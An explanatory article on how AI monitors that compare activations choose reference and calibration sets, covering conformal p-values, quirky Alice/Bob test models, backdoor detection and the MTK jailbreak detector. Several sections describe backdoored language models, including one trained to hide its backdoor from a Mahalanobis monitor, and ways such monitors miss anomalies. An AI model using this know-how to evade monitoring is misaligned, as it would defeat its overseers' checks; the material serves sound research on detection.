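# Choosing the reference population for AI monitors that compare activations

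## Monitors that judge an output by comparison with other outputs

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public often run monitors, which score a prompt or an output and flag it when the score passes a threshold. A flag may block the reply, trigger a slower and more careful check, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Some monitors are designed to detect a known kind of misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Others measure how unusual each new output is compared with a set of examples, most or all of them ordinary. The developer has to choose these examples, and the choice matters because an output that stands out among short conversations about cooking may be typical of long programming sessions.

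The monitors discussed here compare activations inside the network. An activation is the vector, usually a few thousand numbers long, that a layer computes for each token as the model processes a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to people because they are raw numbers. A monitor can use them without anyone reading them, because distances between vectors are easy to compute.

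Monitors that read activations also cost little to run, because the activations already exist by the time the monitor needs them. A second language model that checks every exchange can double the cost of running the first. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples, on activations from one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes detected cyberattack requests about as well as a prompted language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. However, probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

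A probe needs labelled examples of what it should catch. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) worry that a model may respond to cues its supervisors have never thought of and so cannot label. They instead record activations on examples the supervisors trust, then flag activations that differ from these.

### From an activation to a flag

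Two sets of examples enter the decision. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, keep them apart in their notation for jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts that trick a model into answering what its safety training would have it refuse. Write $x$ for the new prompt or output. The reference set $R$ holds the examples that the monitor uses to compute a score $s(x;R)$, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The calibration set $C$ holds benign examples whose scores fix the threshold. If the operator will tolerate flags on a share $\alpha$ of benign cases, the threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the calibration scores:

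$$\tau_\alpha(R,C)=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(c;R):c\in C\}\big)$$

The monitor flags $x$ when its score exceeds the threshold, $s(x;R)>\tau_\alpha(R,C)$. With 200 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.05$, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 190th, which leaves ten above it.

$R$ determines how unusual each output is judged to be, and $C$ sets the threshold for treating an output as too unusual. Replacing $C$ alone moves only the threshold, so every output keeps its score and rank. Replacing $R$ can change the scores and reorder the outputs, and it also moves the threshold because the calibration scores depend on $R$. The examples in each set come from a wider reference population that they should represent, and the two populations need not be the same.

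### Distance from the average and distance to the neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the reference activations, in units of the reference set's own spread:

$$s(x;R)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies across $R$ and how the coordinates vary together. For example, activations might have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a reference mean of (10, 5) and standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. An output at (14, 5) is 4 units from the mean in Euclidean distance but only one standard deviation away, so it scores 1. An output at (10, 7) is only 2 units away but scores 4, because the reference examples vary little in the second coordinate. With a different $R$, whose second coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, the same output at (10, 7) would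 score 1.

The score also depends on the correlation between coordinates. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a point one unit above the mean in both coordinates has a score of about 1.0, while a point one unit above the mean in the first and one unit below it in the second has a score of about 4.5.

Johnston and colleagues compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for each layer from their trusted examples. A simpler version ignores correlations between coordinates and divides each coordinate's deviation from the mean by that coordinate's standard deviation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this version to the change in activation from one layer to the next, on the ground that the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates that vary little on clean input. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks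 the distance from a benign reference distribution while the model writes its reply.

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a set of activations well only if the set forms a single oval cloud. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that real network features are far from the Gaussian distribution usually assumed, partly because the vectors vary so much in length. It also reports that dividing each vector by its length improves detection.

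Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume that the reference activations cluster around a single mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every vector to length one, then scores a new activation by its distance to the $k$-th closest reference activation. A simple example, which omits the scaling, uses single numbers as reference activations, in two clusters: 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12. Their mean is 6.5 and their standard deviation is about 4.6. A new case at 6.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, but its nearest-neighbour score with $k=2$ is 3.5 because no reference activation is closer than that. A case at 11.5, inside the upper cluster, has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 and a nearest-neighbour score of 0.5. The two scores therefore rank these cases in opposite orders, even with the same reference set.

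Some reference sets include bad examples too. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests kNNGuard, which stores activations for 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. At each of nine layers, kNNGuard finds the 13 stored activations closest to that of a new input. The score is roughly the share of these neighbours that come from rejected prompts, with closer neighbours counting for more.

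### Counting a monitor's errors

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share it flags among the cases it should catch. A monitor that flags 30 of 1,000 benign outputs and 40 of 50 harmful ones has an FPR of 3 percent and a TPR of 80 percent. Raising the threshold either lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged.

AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. If two bad cases score 5 and 9 and three benign cases score 1, 4 and 6, the bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

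Monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a strict threshold. One monitor might score 80 percent of bad cases above every benign case and be unable to tell the other 20 percent from benign ones. Another might score every bad case above 90 percent of benign cases but below the top 10 percent. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but at an FPR of 1 percent, the first catches 80 percent of bad cases and the second catches none. This happens because only the highest benign scores affect where a strict threshold falls. For the same reason, *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) found gaps of tens of percentage points between simulated detectors with equal AUROC.

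Reviewers also care about the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false alarms. Bad outputs are often rare, and then the FDR can be high even when the FPR is low. For example, if 10 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a monitor with an FPR of 1 percent and a TPR of 90 percent raises about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones, so about 92 percent of the flags a reviewer checks are false alarms.

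### The conformal p-value

A raw score of 4.1 gives no answer to what Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, call a basic operational question: "how often will I flag normal observations by mistake?" Conformal statistics answers it by ranking the new score among the calibration scores. With $n$ calibration examples, the conformal p-value is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{c\in C:\ s(c;R)\ge s(x;R)\}}{n+1}$$

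The extra 1 counts the new case, which always scores at least as high as itself. A small $p$ means few calibration examples look as unusual as $x$.

The guarantee behind this number assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the $n$ calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Some dependent draws are too, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of variables that all contain the same random shift. Exchangeability requires every case to have the same marginal distribution, so the calibration set and the new case cannot come from different populations.

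The short argument from exchangeability to the guarantee follows the version in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025). It assumes that the new case is benign and, at first, that there are no ties.

1. The operator fixes $R$ before looking at $C$ or $x$. One fixed rule then scores all $n+1$ cases, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too.
2. Suppose someone reveals the $n+1$ score values but hides which case has which. There are $(n+1)!$ ways to assign the values to the cases, and exchangeability makes them all equally likely.
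3. In $n!$ of these assignments the new case has the largest score. That gives a probability of $n!/(n+1)!=1/(n+1)$. The same count applies to the second-largest place, the third, and so on down, so the rank of the new case is uniform.
4. If the new case has the $r$-th largest score, exactly $r-1$ calibration scores exceed it and $p=r/(n+1)$. Hence $p$ takes each of the values $1/(n+1),\,2/(n+1),\,\dots,\,1$ with equal probability.
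5. The probability that $p\le\alpha$ is therefore $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor/(n+1)$, which is never more than $\alpha$.

Ties do no harm, because the formula counts a tied calibration score against the new case and so can only push $p$ up.

The proof doesn't require the score to be useful. A monitor that assigned random scores would satisfy the bound and catch almost nothing. The conformal rule "flag when $p\le\alpha$" is equivalent to a quantile threshold, because it flags scores above the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest calibration score. For $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.05$, both the conformal rule and the plain quantile use the 95th smallest score. For $n=100$, the plain quantile still uses the 95th, which a benign case exceeds with probability 6/101, or 5.9 percent. The conformal rule uses the 96th, which keeps this probability below 5 percent.

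Step 1 is the reason $R$ and $C$ should not share examples. Kuchibhotla considers subtracting an average from every variable. The results stay exchangeable if the average comes from separate data, but not if it comes from all the variables except the last. A monitor that computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from its calibration examples makes the same mistake, because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are then fitted to those examples but not to the new case. The effect can be very large in high dimensions. With Gaussian activations of 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 examples, the examples' own squared Mahalanobis distances average about 4,100, while those of fresh benign cases from the same population average about 22,700. A threshold set from the first group would flag nearly every new case. The nearest-neighbour detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also uses one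 dataset for both jobs. The distortion is probably much milder, but the proof no longer applies.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 5 percent in the guarantee is an average over random draws of both the benign case and the calibration set. An operator usually draws one calibration set and uses it for thousands of decisions. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for independent calibration cases and continuous scores, the FPR varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$.

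For 99 calibration cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the true FPR follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is the target 5 percent and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in ten gives a true FPR above 8 percent. The spread relative to the mean shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so stricter thresholds need more data to reach the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration cases, there is a real chance of an FPR above 1.5 percent when the target is 1 percent.

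They also propose fixing this by raising the p-values just enough that the bound holds at every threshold at once for all but a chosen share $\delta$ of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases and $\delta=0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The monitor misses some bad cases as a result.

To control the FDR across a batch of $m$ outputs, an operator can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the outputs with the $k$ smallest. For example, if five outputs have p-values 0.01, 0.045, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70 and the target FDR $\alpha$ is 0.10, the limits $\alpha k/m$ are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the largest within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three outputs, even though the second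 p-value, 0.045, exceeds its limit of 0.04.

P-values that share a calibration set are not independent, since an unlucky set distorts all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its target, on average over calibration sets. Fisher's test, which pools many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, is less robust. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, Fisher's test at a nominal 5 percent level gives a false alarm about 20 percent of the time.

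The number of calibration examples also limits how small a p-value can be. An output that outscores all $n$ calibration examples has $p=1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with 99 calibration examples can never flag anything at $\alpha=0.005$. The limit is more restrictive when outputs are tested in batches. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's example, with 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and a target FDR of 0.10, Benjamini–Hochberg cannot flag anything unless at least ten p-values are small enough together. Even with a perfect score, the procedure finds on average only 3 percent of the bad outputs if the batch contains five, but it finds all of them if the batch contains ten.

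### One output and two calibration sets

Suppose a company runs a model as a programming assistant. Two hours into a session, the user types a one-line question, and the model gives a two-sentence reply. The monitor uses a fixed reference set and scores the reply at 7.3. The operator has two benign calibration sets: 99 short chats and 99 long coding sessions.

One of the 99 short chats scores above 7.3, so $p=(1+1)/100=0.02$. Of the 99 coding sessions, 19 score above 7.3, so $p=(1+19)/100=0.20$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the monitor flags the reply when comparing it with the short chats but not when comparing it with the coding sessions.

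Both calculations are correct, but the choice of reference population has large effects on how the monitor treats other outputs. The reply scores above the threshold set from the short chats, so the 19 coding sessions that outscored it do too. A monitor with that threshold would flag at least 19 of the 99 benign coding sessions, almost four times its false-alarm budget. The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when the monitored cases come from a different population than the reference cases. Calibrating on the coding sessions instead puts the threshold above 7.3, which at most one of the benign chats can reach. Chat users are then spared false alarms, but a harmful chat also needs a higher score to be flagged.

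Text length affects real monitors in this way, through $R$ as well as $C$. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard, whose stored prompts are all short, on inputs of different lengths with two small open models. On a test of harmful content, its activation score had an average AUROC of 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.554, little better than chance, for inputs above 1,000. Using a separate set of long stored prompts for longer inputs raised the second figure to 0.722. A single mixed set of short and long prompts reached 0.672 and also made the full detector, which adds a text-similarity score, somewhat worse on short inputs. Ronchetti attributes the mixed set's weaker results to the activations forming two separate clusters, which a shared mean and standard deviation fail to distinguish.

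Matching the reference prompts to the input length helped only slightly in detecting answers that a source passage does not support. AUROC fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones, and long reference prompts raised it only to 0.607. Ronchetti attributes the poor performance to using a single activation, from the last token, to represent thousands of tokens of text.

The programming assistant's reply belongs to two classes, brief exchanges and outputs from long coding sessions, and scores as high as 7.3 are rare in one and common in the other. A p-value is a frequency within whichever class supplied the calibration set. The formula takes that class as given, so the operator has to choose it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and lawyers know it from the sentencing in *United States v. Shonubi*.

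## Trusted easy questions as the reference set: the "quirky" language models

The operator of a programming assistant can collect more coding sessions for comparison. People who supervise a model on work they cannot check have less choice, because the only answers they can trust are those to easy questions, and they need the monitor for hard ones. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built test models to measure how well a monitor works when its reference set contains only easy questions.

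These models are "quirky" because each one answers in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. It answers correctly when the name is Alice and follows a faulty rule when the name is Bob. In the addition task, the prompt states a sum and the model replies true or false. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so when the prompt contains his name, the model labels 12 + 14 = 36 true and 12 + 14 = 26 false. In the population task, the model says whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and under Bob's rule it answers yes whenever the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. That rule often gives the right answer, so checking answers is not enough to reveal when the model is using it.

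Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to detect the change of rule itself. It flags an output when the computation behind it seems to differ from the computation behind trusted outputs, without requiring anyone to understand either computation. It is most closely related to the detection of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. Backdoor detectors usually assume that the trigger is a rare word or pattern, but mechanistic anomaly detection avoids such assumptions.

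### The first study

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, producing 96 quirky models. Each task has its own measure of difficulty, such as the smaller of the two numbers in a sum or how small a city is. They label the easiest quarter of the questions as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

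Their reference set contained only Alice's easy questions. They trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answer, then joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question. A question's anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from those of the reference set. They tested how well this score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were nearly perfect on most tasks where the models had clearly learned two ways of answering.

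However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob. A detector could therefore do well by picking up the unfamiliar name, and real anomalies are unlikely to be marked so clearly.

### Two benign populations

Johnston and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on all of the names, so both models could learn which names went with which behaviour. The trusted examples were questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty, paired with the first four Alice-like names. The test examples were questions above the 75th percentile, paired with the last twelve Alice-like or Bob-like names.

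A benign test example therefore differs from the reference set in at least two ways unrelated to Bob's rule: the question is harder and the name is new. EleutherAI shows the effect in an interim report on Mistral. In the middle layers on the Population task, the direction in which activations vary most separates Alice-like from Bob-like prompts. The direction with the second-most variation largely separates the trusted examples from the benign test examples, and EleutherAI suggests that it may track city size. Distance from the trusted mean combines the differences along both directions.

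AUROC can hide this problem because it only compares hard benign questions with hard anomalous ones. Suppose the trusted examples score between 1 and 3, Alice's hard questions between 5 and 7, and Bob's hard questions between 8 and 10. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold set from the trusted examples would flag every hard question, benign or not. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. In conformal statistics terms, easy and hard questions are not exchangeable, so p-values computed from easy questions are not guaranteed to be valid for hard ones.

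The additional names made detection harder. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, AUROC rose only on modular addition and fell substantially on many other tasks. This supports the suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

Two of the tasks also had an unintended shift in their correct answers between easy and hard questions. In SciQ, a set of science questions, each prompt proposes an answer and the model says whether it is right. The correct label was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. In Population, the correct label was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and "false" for all of her hard ones, because the harder cities are the smaller ones. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how the detectors would perform under this shift.

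In these tasks, the reference set contains almost no examples of Alice correctly answering "false", so her correct answers to hard questions may look anomalous. Bob's answers may even look more normal than hers. In SciQ, he accepts any proposed answer that appears in the accompanying passage, so he sometimes says "true", the usual answer in the reference set, when she says "false". This could help explain why some detectors did worse than chance on SciQ. At one layer of Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.384, meaning Alice's questions got higher anomaly scores than Bob's in about 62 percent of pairs.

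A distance score can also rank cases backwards for a geometric reason. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) measured how far hateful posts lay from a reference set of ordinary posts, using features that describe how activations change between layers. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644. The hateful posts had a more distant centre but were more tightly clustered. A group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. If benign cases are centred at distance 2 with a standard deviation of 3, their mean squared distance is 4 + 9 = 13. Anomalous cases centred at distance 3 with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean squared distance of only 9 + 1 = 10.

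Johnston and colleagues did not test either explanation for SciQ. A detector can still work when the labels are reversed. On Population, where the reversal was just as extreme, a detector that used only trusted data reached 0.987 on Mistral.

### Adding unlabelled test data

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides activations, they used attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output. They also used probe-shift features, which estimate how much such a change would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answers. One score uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a short list of active features, and counts the features that never appeared in the trusted set. Another score,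 the local outlier factor, compares how densely reference examples surround a new case with how densely they surround its neighbours.

Some detectors also had access to the whole test set, without labels marking which examples were anomalous. The table gives average AUROC across tasks.

| Data used | Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
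| Trusted only | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Trusted only | Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Trusted only | Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Trusted only | Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Trusted only | Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Trusted only | Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
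| Trusted and unlabelled test | Activations | Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | – |
| Trusted and unlabelled test | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Trusted and unlabelled test | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

For activations, changing the anomaly score while keeping the same trusted set made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new features.

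Quantum entropy did better, at least on Mistral, by changing the comparison set. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test examples vary most. An example's score is a compromise between its distance from the trusted mean and its distance along that direction.

A simple example shows why this can help. Suppose that, after rescaling, harder questions move every test example 5 units in one direction, and Bob's rule moves his half of the examples 6 units in a perpendicular direction. The centre of Alice's hard questions is then 5 units from the trusted mean, and the centre of Bob's is about 7.8 units away. All test examples share the shift of 5 units, so it adds nothing to their variance. Bob's rule adds $0.5\times0.5\times6^2=9$ to the variance in its own direction, so that direction stands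 out. Along it, Alice's centre is at 0 and Bob's is at 6.

The advantage depends on anomalies being common. If Bob's questions made up only 1 percent of the test set, his rule would add $0.01\times0.99\times6^2\approx0.36$ to the variance. The score might then pick out a harmless direction in which hard questions vary more than easy ones. Johnston and colleagues adapted quantum entropy from a method designed for rare anomalies, but note that anomalies were not rare in their data. A score that depends on the whole test batch also gives valid p-values only under extra conditions.

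Using test data did not always help. The likelihood ratio fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how well each explains an example. It did no better than several scores that used only trusted data, and the Gaussian mixture did worse than all of those in the table. The size of quantum entropy's gain is uncertain. EleutherAI's interim report gives the Mahalanobis distance an average of 0.871 on Mistral, compared with 0.816 in the later paper, and the higher figure would roughly halve the gain.

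On Llama, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks but averaged only 0.58 on the other five. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to behave differently under Bob-like names, so there was little for a detector to find. Without those three tasks, the average rises from 0.791 to 0.90 for quantum entropy and from 0.741 to 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance. About three quarters of the remaining gain from the test data comes from one task, judging whether a product review is positive, where AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.789.

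Population is a clearer failure, because Llama had learned Bob's rule there and quantum entropy still reached only 0.538. In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI found that detection depended strongly on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority. The follow-up also describes the extra data for quantum entropy differently, as easy questions under both kinds of name, so it is not entirely clear which comparison set produced the Llama figures.

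Some evidence suggests that the detectors respond to more than wrong answers. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, quantum entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral. It may have detected Bob's rule, or only the model's recognition that a name belongs to the Bob-like group. The experiment cannot separate these because they always occur together.

### Subtracting the distance to a background population

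Another way to deal with irrelevant differences is to add a second reference population. The relative Mahalanobis distance takes the squared distance from the reference set $R$ and subtracts the squared distance from a broad background population $B$, such as a large sample of general text:

$$s(h)=(h-\mu_R)^\top\Sigma_R^{-1}(h-\mu_R)-(h-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(h-\mu_B)$$

If both populations are Gaussian, this score rises with the ratio of the activation's probability density in the background to its density in the reference population. Being unusual adds little to an activation's score if it is equally unusual in both.

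For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates and both populations have a mean of zero. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference set and 5 in the background, and the second has a standard deviation of 1 in both. Activations at (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have an ordinary Mahalanobis distance of 4 from the reference set, but their relative scores are $16-16/25\approx15.4$ and $16-16=0$, respectively.

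This removes false alarms if harmless oddities lie along the second coordinate, but it also hides any anomaly there. It may not help with the shift from easy to hard questions. If difficulty varies widely in the background but little in the trusted set, a hard benign question resembles the first activation and still gets a high score. The background therefore has to vary much more than the reference set in the respects the monitor should catch, but only a little more in those it should ignore.

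In an early application from 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a simplified relative distance to detect harmful or unusual requests so that an assistant could reject them. They reported that it worked better than the ordinary distance. According to Mallen and colleagues, the simplified version subtracts the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so it needs no separate background data.

The simplified formula did worse on the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues found that it lowered the average AUROC from 0.94 to 0.90 with one kind of probe and from 0.95 to 0.89 with another. Johnston and colleagues dropped it after preliminary experiments. These results count against the formula, but neither study tested a real background population.

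Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores, including the relative distance, for detecting hallucinations (statements that the model's source text or expected knowledge does not support). They tested three small open models on four tasks, and the relative distance was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was also in the bottom five in 10 combinations, so subtracting a background did not reduce how often the distance ranked there.

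Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a model's hallucinated answers need not have unusual activations, because the same model also produces its correct answers. They add that the result may depend on the choice of background text, among other things. Hallucination is a different target from a change of rule, but in both cases no choice of background can help if the bad outputs look typical in the features the monitor uses.

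### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

Distances between activations have a further weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, keep the trusted set but compare outputs in another way. They ask how far the trusted examples can explain a new output. Their tool is the influence function, which measures how strongly the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights (the numbers that training sets). The method has four steps:

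1. Record the model's own output for every trusted example and every test example.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights, while a separate set of benign examples keeps the copies close to normal behaviour.
3. For each copy, measure the loss on every recorded output, which is high when the copy finds that output improbable.
4. Correlate the losses for a test example with the losses for each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average marks the test example as anomalous.

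Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four copies. A test example with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the same changes in the weights disrupt both. A test example with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that it relies on different parts of the model.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B with several backdoors. In one, the model insulted the user if their biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method had 0.982. In another, they had trained the model to hide the backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. There, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.660, and the new method had 1.000. The new method is slower, taking about 12 seconds per example, while the activation-based methods take about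 a tenth of a second.

They also report perfect separation of Alice and Bob on a quirky addition task, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so the task did not test the method on the shift from easy to hard questions. The version they used also compared test examples with one another. Addition was already an easy case for detection, since the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on it in Llama, even with harder test questions and new names.

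The method depends on what is in the trusted set. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that users must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs. Checking the answers cannot show which mechanism produced them, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer. In the quirky experiments the names identify the mechanism, but a real supervisor would have no such label. Some impurity may be tolerable. In an image classifier with a backdoor, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, and it barely changed when that 5 percent contained a different trigger.

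The trusted set must also cover the range of normal behaviour. The method treats a mechanism as anomalous if it is absent from the trusted examples, so a legitimate technique that the model uses only on hard problems could seem as anomalous as Bob's rule. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the alarm threshold to give, for instance, a 5 percent false-positive rate on the trusted set. If that set contains only easy questions, the false-positive rate on hard questions could be much higher.

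## A jailbreak detector tested with different reference prompts

The studies of quirky models compared many anomaly scores on one kind of trusted set. Tehabsim and colleagues instead kept one detection method and changed the prompts it uses for comparison. They used Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a jailbreak detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

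MTK reads the activations of the model the attacker is trying to trick. Its reference set contains 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors, and no jailbreaks. Of the benign anchors, 600 are ordinary instructions from two public collections. The other 200 are harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The malicious anchors are undisguised harmful requests, 600 from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 100 from each of two others.

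Zhang and colleagues reason that a jailbreak combines a harmful request with text that makes the model comply. The jailbreak's activations should therefore resemble those of harmful requests in some layers and those of benign prompts in others, while a benign prompt's activations should stay close to those of other benign prompts in every layer.

### From anchors to a trajectory

MTK processes a new prompt in five steps:

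1. Before any prompt arrives, record the activation of each anchor's last token at every layer.
2. Do the same for the new prompt, and at each layer sort all 1,600 anchors by their distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest benign anchors and average their positions in the sorted list. This average is the prompt's rank at that layer.
4. Put the ranks from all layers into one list, the prompt's trajectory.
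5. Score the trajectory with an Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that has learned from benign trajectories, and flag the prompt if the score exceeds the threshold.

The rank can be written in a form that shows what it depends on. Let $k$ be the number of benign neighbours, which is ten by default, and let $m_\ell(j)$ be the number of malicious anchors that lie closer to the prompt at layer $\ell$ than the $j$-th nearest benign anchor does. That benign anchor has $j-1$ benign anchors and $m_\ell(j)$ malicious ones ahead of it, so its position is $j+m_\ell(j)$. The average over the $k$ nearest is

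$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(j+m_\ell(j)\big)=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_\ell(j)$$

For $k=10$ the first term is always 5.5, so the rank varies only with the number of malicious anchors that come before the nearest benign ones. The distances affect the rank only by determining the order of the anchors.

A small example uses six anchors and $k=2$. B stands for a benign anchor and M for a malicious one.

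| Reference set | Order, nearest first | Positions of the two nearest B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | M B M B B M | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| A very close M in place of the farthest M | M M B M B B | 3 and 5 | 4 |
| A distant M in place of the nearest M | B M B B M M | 1 and 3 | 2 |

The prompt and the benign anchors are the same in all three rows, but replacing one malicious anchor raises or lowers the rank by 1. Some replacements have no effect. In the original order, for example, the last M comes after both benign anchors that count, so replacing it with an M at the same distance or farther away would leave the rank at 3.

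In the full detector, replacing a few hundred anchors can therefore barely change one prompt's trajectory but greatly change another's. For example, if 200 new malicious anchors are all closer to a prompt than any benign anchor is, and the 200 they replace were all far away, the rank rises by 200.

### What the Isolation Forest detects

An Isolation Forest consists of many random decision trees, 500 in MTK. Each tree splits the training trajectories into two groups by picking a random layer and a random cut-off between the lowest and highest ranks at that layer. It then splits each group the same way until every trajectory is alone. Unusual trajectories tend to be alone after a few splits, so a prompt that needs fewer splits on average gets a higher anomaly score.

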